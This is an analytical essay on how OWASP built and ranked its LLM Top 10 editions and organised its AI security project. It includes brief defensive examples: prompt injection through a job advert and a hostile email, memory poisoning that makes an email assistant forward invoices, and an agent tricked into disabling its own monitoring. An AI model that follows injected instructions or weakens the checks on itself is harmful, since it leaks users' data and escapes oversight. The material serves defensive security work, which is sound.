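The outcome was closest to the second. Plugin design, which the volunteers had built around a months-old product feature in 2023, disappeared after one edition. An expanded excessive agency entry, now covering agents and plugins, rose from eighth place to sixth. System prompts got their own entry, but agents did not, although voters had picked them out as a rising concern. OWASP has not explained the difference. The reason may be that agents were changing quickly and already fit under excessive agency.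 The project had also promised in its August newsletter to set up a working group on agents whatever happened to the list, so the subject would still be covered. That group's work led to the separate agentic list in December 2025.

### The October vote

In its October 2024 newsletter, OWASP let readers choose up to ten of 12 candidates. The wiki's lists from the previous week suggest that these were eight entries from the 2023 list, some renamed, and four new ones: RAG, system prompt leakage, backdoor attacks and insecure design. All except backdoor attacks and insecure design correspond to entries on the published list.

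So the final public vote probably removed only two candidates. If the form asked only for ten choices, the vote was also a weak way to rank the other ten. Suppose 100 people voted and each used all ten votes. The 12 candidates would share 1,000 votes, an average of about 83 each, and none could get more than 100. A vote would show only that the voter had not put that candidate in the bottom two. A voter who considered prompt injection the worst risk by far and one who ranked it tenth would each add one vote to its total.

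The form may also have asked for an order of preference, but the newsletter does not mention one. Another group could easily fix this by asking voters to rank the candidates, or to score each risk's likelihood and harm separately, and then publishing the formula.

The newsletter also did voters a disservice. While voting was still open, its comparison with the 2023 list described RAG, backdoor attacks and system prompt leakage as "key new entries", as though the result were already known. Backdoor attacks still lost, so the comparison cannot have had an overwhelming effect, but a neutral description of the candidates would have been better.

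Editing continued after the vote and changed more than the wording. The RAG entry became "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, and many RAG systems search for documents by comparing these lists. The new title names one part of RAG, whereas the candidate readers had seen was named after the whole technique. The team was finalising the entries and layout at its October 23 meeting, according to OWASP's *Episode 23* (2024). It was collecting corrections to a release candidate on November 6, according to OWASP's *Episode 24* (2024).

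The writers also had to decide what "prompt injection" included, because the vote covered only the name. They counted jailbreaking, in which an attacker gets a model to disregard its safety rules, as one form of it, and they included accidents too. In one example, a company hides an instruction in a job advertisement to detect applications written with AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by asking a model to improve his résumé.

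### Why data did not decide the order

Wilson had said that version 2.0 would put a new emphasis on gathering data. A group called the Data Collective, led by Guilherme Junior, took on the job. On its wiki page, OWASP's *Data Gathering Methodology*, the group promised in January 2024 to help prioritise vulnerabilities using real-world data. At that point the group had a literature review, in which a script sorted research papers by method, topic, region and period. Such a collection can help someone write an entry, but it measures what researchers study, not how often attackers succeed.

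In *Call for Data!*, Guilherme Junior (2024) then invited outside security professionals, companies and researchers to send datasets between May 20 and June 30. Donors were to follow a template so that the team could combine records from different sources, and the team planned to analyze the data in July. The post went up on May 30, ten days into the six-week window and before the upload link was available. In July, after the deadline, the group was still requesting data in its newsletter and telling readers that the data would "form the basis for v2".

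In their letter at the front of the 2025 edition, Wilson and Dawson credit brainstorming, voting and feedback from professionals, and mention no dataset. OWASP first analysed a body of real incidents for the 2026 edition, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The project did not publicly explain what came of the 2024 call. The short window and late start cannot have helped, but the records themselves posed a more basic problem.

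Other OWASP lists draw on CVE records (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the main public catalogue of flaws in particular products). Wilson told Mello that the descriptions in such records were poorly suited to LLM risks, and that the team was working with MITRE and others on a standard way to record those risks. He contrasted them with SQL injection, where a tester can get a yes-or-no answer on whether an application lets untrusted text into its database commands. Every language model takes in untrusted text, so it is more useful to ask how vulnerable the application is and in what way.

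This undermines the method behind the web Top 10, which measures the share of applications with a given flaw. Nearly every LLM application would count as exposed to prompt injection, and that share would not distinguish an assistant that can only write a misleading summary from one that can empty the inbox. Individual products sometimes get a CVE record, and the 2025 edition cites one for an email assistant (CVE-2024-5184), but a handful of such records is too few to rank ten categories.

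### Who voted, and who merged

Voters on a list like this are self-selected, and a different group can rank the risks very differently. In an undated poll on Gartner's website, 169 people picked the risks from the 2023 edition that most concerned them for the immediate future. Insecure output handling came first with 40% and sensitive information disclosure second with 29%. Prompt injection got 13%, behind six other risks. In its 2025 edition, OWASP put prompt injection first and moved output handling from second place to fifth.

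Gartner's respondents were also self-selected, and many people who worry about output handling may be worrying about the effects of prompt injection without using the term. The poll is therefore no better a guide to the true order than OWASP's vote, but it does show how much the order can depend on who answers and how the question is worded. When OWASP (2024) released the 2025 edition, it described a community of more than 5,500 members, including over 500 experts. Without a turnout figure, readers cannot tell whether thousands of them voted or only a few dozen.

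Similar candidates can also distort a vote. If 100 people had one vote each and 40 of them cared most about system prompts, they might split evenly between C06 and C27. Each would then get 20 votes and lose to a subject with 25 supporters. The June vote avoided this by letting people judge every candidate separately. But that method can make a duplicated subject look more prominent, because both candidates collect support.

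Overlap may still have mattered in October. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model during training, which makes it a kind of data or model poisoning. A voter who had to leave out two of the 12 could sensibly have left out backdoors, reasoning that the poisoning entry covered them, so the candidate's failure does not show that voters thought backdoors unimportant.

Merging duplicates before a vote solves this but gives considerable power to the people who do it, who in this case had their own proposals. OWASP's GitHub log for one week in May shows Dawson accepting other people's submissions and adding six candidates himself. Wilson added one on resource exhaustion, which largely overlapped with Dawson's on unrestricted resource consumption. The two were combined as Unbounded Consumption, with Dawson as lead. He was also responsible for three other entries or candidates in the September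 list. Sankar led the RAG candidate and used the newsletter, which the other leads did not control, to ask readers to vote for it.

None of this looks like an attempt to rig the list. Sankar joked about his "shameless plug", and everyone could read the candidates. The two that failed in October were backdoor attacks, which Dawson led, and insecure design, which he had submitted and Sotiropoulos led, so a place on the core team did not guarantee success. In volunteer projects, the people who do most of the work also normally write most of the proposals. But an outsider whose idea disappeared in July could not learn whether the team had judged it unimportant, merged it into another entry or simply preferred its own version. Publishing a one-line explanation for each of the 34 candidates would have solved this with little effort.

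### Seeing risks before the databases do

Wilson argues for asking practitioners because they can report "emerging risks that they're seeing that may not be showing up in our data". The web Top 10 reserves two of its ten places for practitioners' choices for the same reason. An attack is recorded only after someone builds a vulnerable product, someone else attacks it and a third person writes it up in a usable form. People who test and defend these systems hear about problems when the vulnerable product is built.

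Supply chain risks are the best example from this list. Wilson says they were mostly theoretical when the volunteers included them in 2023. By late 2024 he could point to poisoned models and tainted datasets, and he called the AI supply chain "a dumpster fire of epic proportions". The entry rose from fifth place to third, as Klondike had thought it might. A team that waited for recorded cases would have left these risks out of the first edition, when developers were choosing which models and components to build on. RAG is similar. Wilson says some form of it had become the default design for company applications before there was much guidance on securing it.

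Wilson picked these successes afterwards, though. Plugin design and model theft were both on the 2023 list, but neither kept its own entry in 2025. Practitioners also hear most about the risks their colleagues are already discussing, so a vote can measure attention as much as danger. Their judgment is good evidence that a risk belongs on the list, but much weaker evidence that it should rank third rather than sixth. OWASP could not check the order until it had incidents to compare with the votes. When it made that comparison for the 2026 edition, the two differed in several places.

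## Checking the vote against recorded incidents: the 2026 edition

Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros led work on the 2026 edition, according to Cyber Security News. For the first time, the Project compared the community's vote with a large collection of real cases. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the Project had never before had enough data to weigh in the decision. It gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The volunteers then built classifiers, programs that read each record and assign it to a risk category, and found that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort.

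OWASP loosely calls all of these records incidents. Vulnerability databases list flaws in products, many of which researchers report before anyone exploits them, while harm databases list events that harmed someone. The total therefore combines potential and actual harm.

The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The leads reasoned that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data should not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry "by a tier" where opinion and evidence differed widely, but too little for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

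The web Top 10 relies more on data, using test results to fill eight of its ten places. The LLM team had good reason to be more cautious, because the web team can calculate what share of tested applications had a given flaw, but nobody knows how many LLM applications ran without trouble while these incidents occurred. Still, the choice of one quarter is also a judgment, and the data don't show that it is more correct than a tenth or a third.

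In its September press release, OWASP (2026) says only that the research drew on thousands of incidents, and its page for the edition is equally brief. Neither gives the names of the databases, the dates of the records, the classifiers' error rate or the formula for combining the two rankings. The leads' remark about a noisy year suggests that the records cover roughly one year.

The error rate and the 1,075 records (14% of the total) that the team could not sort matter most for small categories. In a hypothetical case where prompt injection accounted for 2% of the sorted records, it would have about 130 records, about an eighth of the number left unsorted.

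### The new order

Some early reports listed the lower entries in the wrong order, and OWASP's own website added to the confusion. Eric (2026) noted in iThome's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that on August 5 the list's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, while another page on the site already offered the new one. He worked from the official PDF, and his order matches the one in an SC Media article that the Project helped to produce.

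| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | Notable in the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Adds instructions hidden in images and audio |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Counts logs and tool requests as possible leaks |
| 3 | Excessive Agency | 6 | Refers readers to the agentic list |
| 4 | Supply Chain | 3 | Adds model files that are not what they claim to be |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Adds sabotage during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) |
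| 6 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Concentrates on attackers who cheaply trigger costly computation |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Adds errors that other software acts on |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Replaces System Prompt Leakage and covers all hidden instructions |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Same scope as before |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Adds command terminals, links that load automatically and insecure generated code |

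The effect of the incident data is the difference between the final 2026 order and the order that the 2026 vote alone would have produced. Changes since 2025 don't isolate that effect, because the 2025 order came from a different vote on somewhat different entries. Unbounded consumption, for example, climbed four places because practitioners rated it higher, according to Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A plausible reason for their concern, which Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security gave to ReversingLabs, is that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, each of which costs money.

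### What a 75/25 average would do to prompt injection

Voters put prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the edition, reported that it would have fallen outside the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. It still finished first overall, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of a 75/25 split.

An entry can miss a top ten only if at least ten other categories rank above it, so the volunteers must have sorted the records into at least eleven categories. Respan (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10*, reports that OWASP decided against new categories for four risks and put each into an existing entry. Those four may have been among the other categories. One of them, hiding instructions in images and audio, went into prompt injection. If the team counted those attacks separately and merged them afterwards, prompt injection's own count would be too low.

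Suppose the team simply averaged the two ranks, and that prompt injection came eleventh by incidents. Its score would be:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

A lower score is better. An entry ranked second on both measures would score 2, and one ranked third on both would score 3. Prompt injection would therefore drop to third place, or lower if it had ranked below eleventh by incidents. It could stay ahead of an entry ranked second on both only if incidents had less than a tenth of the weight.

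The rival's ranks are illustrative but realistic. Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and OWASP reported that opinion and evidence corresponded closely for it. For prompt injection to win with an average rank of 3.5, sensitive information disclosure would have had to rank fourth or lower on both measures, and an entry with those ranks would be unlikely to finish second. The team therefore almost certainly did not average ranks.

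It may have averaged scores, which preserve the size of a lead. Take these invented scores out of 100, where higher is worse for security:

| | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 10 | 73.75 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 75 | 60 | 71.25 |

Prompt injection wins narrowly. If voters had given the second entry 80 instead of 75, its combined score would have been 75 and it would have come first. With these weights, an entry with a lower incident score than another can outrank it only if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incidents. So prompt injection could have kept its place legitimately if voters thought it much worse than anything else.

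The result also depends on how the vote and incident numbers are scaled, which the announced weights don't show. With eleven or more categories, most will have a fairly small share of the incidents. Suppose vote scores ran from 40 to 90 while incident shares ran from 2% to 25%, and the team combined the raw numbers. After weighting, the vote could separate two entries by up to 37.5 points and the incidents by less than six. The incidents would then have much less influence than their nominal weight of a quarter.

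"By a tier" could also mean that the team sorted entries into broad groups. Without some further rule, prompt injection would still score below an entry in the top group on both measures. If the top group were worth three points, the middle two and the bottom one, prompt injection would get 2.5 and the other entry would get 3.

The leads may instead have used their discretion, though published accounts differ on whether they did. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determines every final rank, which leaves no room for exceptions. Invicti writes that prompt injection holds first place mainly because of the leads' explanation for its low count. If Invicti is right, the leads set aside the formula in the one case where it gave a surprising result, and the new check on the vote is weaker than it looks. Averaged scores are the simpler explanation and fit ReversingLabs's account, but confirming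 it would require the vote and incident scores for every entry.

Misinformation's final place, seventh, is easier to explain. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident count. An entry ranked tenth by voters and first by incidents would have a weighted average of 7.75, and one ranked ninth and second would average 7.25. Either would fit seventh place. These ranks are also illustrations. Because incidents carry only a quarter of the weight, the most common kind of failure in the entire collection could still finish in the bottom half of the list if voters ranked it low.

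### Where opinion and evidence agreed

The vote and the recorded incidents agreed on sensitive information disclosure and on excessive agency. Accounts differ on which agreement was closer. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, chose excessive agency in the press release, while Respan reports that OWASP expresses the most confidence in its ranking of sensitive information disclosure.

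Excessive agency is the more informative case because its ranking changed. The entry covers assistants with more functions, permissions or freedom to act than their job requires. The Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術 (2026), in *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回*, notes that OWASP added little to this entry's text, and concludes that a risk people had already described was now showing up in practice. That seems right, since most applications in 2023 could do little more than produce text, and by 2026 many could change files, call other services and spend money.

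Agreement between the vote and the recorded incidents is weaker evidence because the two aren't independent. Practitioners read about incidents, so a spectacular case, such as an agent wiping a company's database, can enter the collection and also influence hundreds of votes. Both measures can then overstate risks that have recently been in the news.

### Is prompt injection well defended or overrated?

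The leads attribute the low count to a "defense effect". They argue that security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clean examples reach public databases and the count understates the danger. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP tool, went further and told ReversingLabs that the low count is a sign that defences are working.

This could be true. Few people would call fire a minor risk to tall buildings because sprinklers put most fires out. But a risk that people overrate would also produce a low count and a lot of spending on defence, so neither of those facts can decide between the two explanations. Other evidence could:

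- **Blocked attempts.** If defences are responsible, the logs of well-protected companies should contain many serious attacks that failed. If attackers rarely bother, the logs should be fairly quiet.
- **Poorly defended applications.** Small companies and hobbyists often connect a model to their data with little protection. Under the leads' explanation, they should suffer far more injection incidents per application than large companies with security teams. If injection is overrated, both rates should be low.
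- **Changes over time.** When a company adopts a good defence, its incidents should fall from a level that was previously high.
- **A second reading of the records.** Someone could take a sample of incidents filed under other categories and look for an injected instruction at the start of each.

Penetration testers can help by measuring how often an attack succeeds with the defences switched off. Their results show what an attacker could do but give little evidence of how often attackers try.

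The known timing of incidents does little to support the leads' view. Defences were at their weakest in 2023, yet the volunteers found almost no recorded incidents of any kind from that year. This is only weak evidence against the leads' view, because there were few applications worth attacking and hardly anyone was keeping records.

A bigger difficulty is that defence affects the incident counts in every category. Companies have worked for decades to keep personal data from leaking, with far larger budgets than they devote to prompt injection, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranked high by incidents. Anyone who corrects one count for defence should correct the others too, because correcting only one favours whichever entry the experts already thought important.

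How people file incidents may explain more of the gap than defence does. Suppose a hostile email gets an assistant to forward a confidential contract to a stranger. The attack began with prompt injection, succeeded because the assistant had permission to send mail, and ended in the disclosure of sensitive information. The victim knows about the disclosure, but finding the injected instruction takes an investigation, which the victim may never carry out or publish. A classifier that assigns one category per record will tend to choose disclosure.

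A diagram in the 2026 edition, which Eric describes as three rings, supports this suspicion. The outer ring shows the ways an attack gets in, the middle ring shows the weaknesses that make it worse, and the centre shows the resulting harms. Prompt injection is in the outer ring, while disclosure and misinformation, which both scored high in the incident count, are in the centre. This pattern would appear if public records described results more reliably than causes, however well companies defended themselves.

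Ranking prompt injection first is still a defensible judgment about what could go wrong. The attack works on every current model to some degree, and its consequences grow with every tool an agent can use. But the incident data do not confirm the ranking, and the leads' explanation is a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested publicly.

### How reporting distorts the other counts

Incidents in some categories are much more likely to reach a database than those in others. Privacy laws in many countries require companies to report leaks of personal data, which helps get cases of sensitive information disclosure recorded. Supply chain and output handling flaws suit a vulnerability database because someone can name the faulty product, the version and the fix. Improper output handling still came last, so either it ranked lower on incidents than expected or voters placed it very low. Patel warns against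 reading its fall as a sign of safety, since the entries above it became more urgent and its own scope grew.

Other categories are probably underreported. A poisoned model can behave normally until somebody uses the secret trigger, so its owner may never learn of the problem. An attacker who infers the contents of another customer's documents by querying a shared search index may leave no obvious trace. A company can see runaway computing costs on its bill, but they are embarrassing and it has little reason to disclose them.

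Excessive agency is a mixed case because people notice quickly when an agent deletes their files, but a company that can restore a backup may keep quiet about it. New law will not necessarily change this. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that the European reporting rules that took effect in September 2026 are aimed elsewhere.

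Counts also don't measure severity. A chatbot that invents a shop's opening hours and an agent that destroys a customer database could each appear as one record. The web Top 10 adjusts for severity, but OWASP's short descriptions of the 2026 method mention no such step.

### The misinformation gap

Misinformation had the widest gap between opinion and evidence of any entry. OWASP uses the term for false, incomplete or unsupported output that is credible enough to affect a person's decision or another program's action. The main worry in the 2025 edition was that people would believe a fluent answer, while the 2026 edition focuses more on software that acts on the answer. For example, the email assistant might misread a supplier's message and report that an order is cancelled. If it can also place orders, it may buy the same goods twice, even though nobody attacked it.

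Invicti gives a less dramatic example, in which a coding assistant reports a serious vulnerability that does not exist and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. Across many teams, such errors could waste a lot of engineers' time, but most of them would never appear in a security bulletin.

Mend.io suggests that voters underrated misinformation because they are used to thinking about attackers. This is plausible, because people who have spent their careers keeping intruders out may see a wrong answer as a quality problem outside their responsibility.

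Mend.io has less support for its conclusion that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. The data are counts of records, and a high count is not evidence of a high cost.

The choice of databases could also have produced part of the gap. Vulnerability databases record almost no false statements, whereas harm databases collect them. In a hypothetical case, 60% of harm records and no vulnerability records concern misinformation. If 639 of the sorted records came from the harm database, misinformation would make up 6% of the total. If 3,000 did, it would make up 27% and would probably rank first. The volunteers' choice of sources would account for the whole difference, since false answers would be equally common in both cases.

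The incident count is a poor guide to whether misinformation should rank second or seventh, but it is much better evidence that the voters had a blind spot. Hundreds of practitioners can overlook a kind of failure that recurs in the records, and checking the vote against those records is the only part of the process that would have caught it. A team whose application acts on a model's output should take misinformation more seriously than seventh place suggests, and check important claims against a reliable source before the application acts on them.

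### Building for a model that will be fooled

The leads open the edition by telling developers to give up on a model that nobody can fool and to design the rest of the system so that "nothing important breaks" when the model fails. Wilson told ReversingLabs that in 2023 prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful programmers can largely avoid. He now considers prompt injection inevitable, and thinks attackers are improving their methods faster than models are learning to recognise them.

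No defence inside the model is certain to work, so an attacker who can easily try many times will eventually succeed. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore has to enforce it in the ordinary software around the model.

For the email assistant, this means a login that can read mail but not delete it, expires quickly and is easy to cancel. If the assistant needs to delete something, separate code should check the request against fixed rules before carrying it out. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorization software, says that limiting an agent to one record instead of the whole database turns "a breach into a log entry".

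This advice is sound whether or not prompt injection deserves first place, because a limit on deletions protects the inbox from both an attacker's instruction and the model's own mistake. In that respect, the misinformation records support the leads' advice better than the injection records do.

The leads also say they can now back the advice with evidence. The evidence suggests that a good deal of damage happens where agents have too much power, but it does not show how much damage strict limits prevent, because it does not compare applications that had such limits with applications that did not.

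Hayes would spend less on hardening the model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can do. This advice may conflict with the leads' claim that defences are keeping the injection count low. If those defences are filters and better-trained models, a company that cuts them can expect more successful attacks. If they are limits on what the model can do, Hayes is right and the low count suggests that containment works. The leads don't distinguish between the two, and a company needs to know which it is to decide where to spend its money.

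Containment also doesn't address some of the risks on the list. Pete Pickerill of Liquibase exaggerated when he told ReversingLabs that every mitigation on the list limits damage after an attack succeeds. Eric reviewed the mitigations for all ten entries and found that about six rely mainly on minimal permissions, access checks outside the model and safe handling of output. Supply chain and poisoning risks require developers to check where models and data came from. Unbounded consumption requires spending limits, and misinformation requires a person or system to check facts.

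### The objection to restricting agents

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the high rank for excessive agency. He argues that the best way to secure a complex system is to let AI find and repair its weaknesses, with people giving only general direction. An agent needs the power to make changes to do this, and in his view, taking that power away for safety would make the system less capable and, because it could not repair itself, less secure.

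Maccherone accepts the advice on containment in principle but expects companies to apply it badly, by adding one approval step after another. Reviewers can read and approve ordinary code before release, but an agent decides what to do while it is running and rarely does exactly the same thing twice, so there is no finished behaviour to approve. He would rather detect failures quickly, find their cause and let the system adapt, much as engineers keep large websites running.

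He is right that restrictions have drawbacks and that nobody can approve every action in advance. AI systems are now good enough at finding security flaws that keeping them away from a company's own code could be a serious handicap. But the list ranks problems, so excessive agency belongs near the top if agents with too much power are causing a large share of the damage, even if the usual remedy is a bad one.

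The entry also allows the agent he wants, because OWASP objects only to power beyond what the task needs. A repair agent needs permission to edit code, so granting that permission is not excessive, but it probably does not need access to the payroll. This kind of limit does not depend on predicting what the agent will do. If its login cannot reach the payroll, no sequence of actions, however novel, will get it there through that login.

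His preference for feedback over control works best when people can undo the damage. A company can restore a deleted inbox from a backup and adjust the agent to prevent a repeat, but it cannot call back a confidential contract that the agent has sent to a competitor. An attacker could also fool an agent that can repair its own defences into weakening them, and the agent might then disable the monitoring meant to reveal the mistake. A sensible design would give such an agent wide freedom to make reversible changes, but keep irreversible actions and the monitoring outside its control.

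## Dividing the work: from one list to a project with many working groups

An entry in the LLM list can warn a developer about an agent with too much power, but it is too short to explain how to design limits on that power, test them and decide who in a company is responsible for them. The volunteers began writing longer documents on these topics within months of the list's first edition.

### A checklist for people who do not write code

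The earliest was the LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist, written for compliance staff and chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives in charge of a company's security. A CISO will probably never edit the email assistant's system prompt. They do have to decide whether employees may use the assistant and who is responsible when it deletes the wrong messages, and a list of ten technical risks is little help with either decision.

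In a history of the Project, OWASP dates the checklist to April 2024. That is either slightly too late or the date of a later version, because OWASP was already describing the checklist's good reception when it announced the wider charter that month. That reception was one reason for the new charter. The group now meant to produce a range of documents for different readers, and the roles in its new core team reflected this. Ten of the 16 members had specific roles, and only Dawson was assigned to lead the list. Sandy Dunn led the checklist, while others handled standards, translation, publicity and outreach to industry.

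The five candidates about people who use AI to attack others also did not fit naturally in the list. In September 2024, the Project's threat intelligence group covered one such attack, deepfakes, in a separate guide.

In January 2025 the Project also published a guide to red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. The LLM list gives testers ten kinds of weakness to look for, and the guide covers the testing itself.

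OWASP's *Initiatives* lists eight working groups, and the LLM list makes a ninth:

| Initiative | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| LLM list | Leading risks in LLM applications | Third edition, August 2026 |
| Governance Checklist | Decisions for executives and compliance staff | Checklist, early 2024 |
| Secure AI Adoption | Running a company's AI security programme | Centre of excellence guide, October 2024; COMPASS, a dashboard of threats and defences |
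| Threat Intelligence | Attackers' use of AI, for example to write exploits | Deepfake guide, September 2024 |
| AI Security Landscape | Security products and open-source tools | Guide, October 2024, with quarterly updates |
| AI Red Teaming | Testing models and applications | Guide, January 2025 |
| Agentic App Security | Agents | Threat guide, February 2025; agentic list, December 2025 |
| AIBOM Generator | Inventories of what went into a model | Tool for models on the sharing site Hugging Face, 2025 |
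| Data Security | Data that models and agents collect and use | Best-practice guides, November 2026 |

This arrangement lets a group publish when its work is ready, without waiting for the next edition of the list, but it also leads to duplication. A CISO can now choose between the checklist, the centre of excellence guide and COMPASS, and OWASP's history describes the first two in identical words. According to OWASP's *Secure AI Adoption and Governance*, that initiative builds on the earlier documents, so one group could merge them and retire the originals.

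The list is also no longer central to the Project's formal purpose. The current charter from OWASP has five objectives, and only one mentions the LLM list.

### The new name and the flagship title

By early 2025, a project named after a top ten list was publishing guides to deepfakes, red teaming and agents. On February 25, Steve Springett, vice chair of OWASP's global board, asked the foundation's project committee to consider two projects for flagship status in an OWASP mailing list thread, *Flagship status for two AI projects* (Springett, 2025). They were the LLM project, then at the lab level of maturity, and the AI Exchange, a broader guide to AI security, then at the incubator level.

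Scott Clinton, who co-chairs the Project with Wilson, replied that the team was about to rename it in response to the committee's earlier feedback. The LLM list would become one initiative alongside the others, which would protect its integrity as a separate piece of work. Björn Kimminich, reporting from the committee's meeting, welcomed the change because the committee had already proposed a name that made it clearer that this was an umbrella project. Starr Brown, OWASP's director of projects, said the team would use both the old and new brands for a year to avoid losing recognition.

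In its public announcement, OWASP (2025) attributed the new name to the list's popularity and the Project's wider work. It did not mention the committee, but both explanations can be true.

Clinton also reported that the red-teaming and agent guides each attracted more views at first than the LLM list had. This suggests demand for more than a list, although the guides also benefited from the large audience the Project had by 2025.

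The committee and Springett disagreed about whether anyone else had to examine the project before the board granted it the flagship title. Kimminich wrote that the title was separate from the maturity levels and needed no endorsement from the committee. He thought the decision belonged to the board alone because it could depend on strategic or political factors that the committee knew little about. Springett replied by quoting the committee's charter, under which the committee evaluates requests for flagship status and makes a recommendation to the board. If the committee could not do this, he wrote, OWASP should change the charter.

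Springett said he would put a motion to the board himself. On March 27, OWASP announced the new name and the flagship title together. Andrew van der Stock, the foundation's director, said that a flagship project must be mature, active and strategic, and that the board votes "after a thorough evaluation". The board may have done its own evaluation, but the committee evidently did not think evaluating the projects was its job. Maturity also cannot have counted for much, because the AI Exchange went from the lowest level to flagship in the same month. Kimminich described the decision as a strategic choice, which fits the facts better.

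### Who decides

The Project has its own board, which is separate from the global board that OWASP's members elect. OWASP's *Project Governance*, adapted from a general model for open-source projects, sets out four main roles:

| Role | How someone gets it | Main powers | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board member | Simple majority of the current board and core team, for two years | Approves budgets, settles disputes, appoints leaders | Two-thirds of the board |
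| Core project management team member | Appointment by the board, or leadership of an approved initiative | Runs the Project day to day, approves initiatives | Two-thirds of the board |
| Initiative lead | A successful proposal | Sets an initiative's goals and schedule | Two-thirds of the core team or of the board |
| Contributor | Doing some work | Proposes changes and joins discussions | No rule |

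Most decisions are made by lazy consensus, without a vote. For example, a contributor who wants to add an example to a guide proposes it on Slack, and the proposal passes if nobody objects within 72 hours. The delay gives volunteers in other time zones a chance to read it. If someone objects and discussion does not settle the matter, it goes to the initiative lead, then the core team and finally the board.

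Questions about the Project's strategy or legal standing require a formal vote. Anyone can express an opinion, but only initiative leads, core team members and board members have binding votes. The rules contain no exception for the public votes on the LLM list, so, read literally, they make those votes advisory.

The board and the core team each have a quorum of 51%. At a meeting, a proposal needs a simple majority of those present, but in an electronic vote it needs a majority of everyone entitled to vote. In a core team of 20, for example, six votes can carry a decision at a meeting of 11, the minimum for a quorum, while an electronic vote requires 11. Not voting therefore hurts a proposal in an electronic vote, whereas silence helps it under lazy consensus.

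Power stays within a fairly small group. The board appoints part of the core team, and the board and core team together choose the next board. Contributors have no vote in that election, however much they have written. The board can also change any rule by itself, while amendments from anyone else need core team review and board approval.

This is a reasonable way to run a young volunteer project, where the people doing most of the work usually know best what is practical and long arguments about governance would drive others away. But it gives contributors little protection if they fall out with the leadership. They can try to persuade a lead, appeal to the foundation or, as in any OWASP project, leave with a copy of the material. Under the rules, the Project must also document major decisions and publish them, which is especially important when the people affected cannot vote.

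### One proposal, from first page to vote

Suppose a volunteer wants the Project to produce a guide to testing email assistants. She first fills in a one- or two-page template with the goals, planned documents and schedule. She also names any co-proposers and states whether she already has a team or needs to recruit one.

A proposer can request money for test accounts or software, but every proposal must include a version that costs nothing. This is a good rule because it prevents an initiative from depending entirely on outside funding and makes the proposer work out what volunteers could achieve without it.

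The core team then checks whether the guide fits the Project's aims and whether she has enough people. They might point out that the red-teaming initiative already covers half of her plan and ask her to narrow it. The team aims to finish this review within four weeks, unless the changes require further research.

She revises the proposal and posts the final version to the core team's Slack channel. This version needs firm dates and enough contributors to meet them. The core team and the board vote over 72 hours, and a simple majority approves the initiative. The rules do not make clear whether this means a majority of all members or of those who vote. This could decide the outcome for a small specialist proposal that most members ignore.

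Once the volunteer wins, she becomes an initiative lead and joins the core team with a binding vote. She has to report progress every two weeks. If she leaves and nobody replaces her, or if the group stops working, the board can retire the initiative.

The process tests whether a group can finish what it promises more than whether another guide is needed. It has no step for asking intended readers what they lack, and it doesn't require a new group to remove or merge an older document. With nine initiatives already publishing, adding those two steps would probably prevent more duplication than a longer review would.

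### How the volunteers made the agentic list

When OWASP (2024) launched the promised working group on agents, the Agentic Security Initiative, in December 2024, it explained that agents extend the problem of excessive agency. They make and adjust plans, keep memories, choose tools and work with other agents, and each ability gives an attacker something new to exploit.

Memory is a good example. Suppose the email assistant keeps notes between sessions, and a hostile message causes it to save a note to send copies of all invoices to a certain address. The user deletes the message, but the assistant keeps following the note for weeks. A developer who thinks only about the tools and permissions available during one request could easily miss this. Human approval also becomes less reliable when several agents pass work to each other faster than anyone can read it.

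The group published its threat guide, *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, in February 2025, as promised. The guide defines the main terms, describes how attackers could reach an agent, sorts the threats into a taxonomy and suggests defences. The group then published more documents on threat modelling, secure development and governance, as well as short guides to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools.

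The agent group wrote its longer guides before its list, whereas the LLM volunteers had started with the list. By mid-2025 the agent group had a collection of guides and needed a short introduction to them. Its leaders opened the first public draft of the agentic list to consultation in August, on a video call that linked gatherings in Athens, Las Vegas, London and Tel Aviv. OWASP had 184 sign-ups for the call.

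According to OWASP's *Agentic Security Top 10 Global Kick-off Livestream*, the task was to refine the threat guide and condense it into a prioritised top ten. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, described the result as a combination of real incidents and expert views. None of OWASP's accounts mentions a public vote, a turnout figure or a formula for the order. The people running the work seem to have made the choice themselves, and they then revised it in response to comments. This avoids a self-selected electorate but leaves readers with even less information about why one entry ranks above another.

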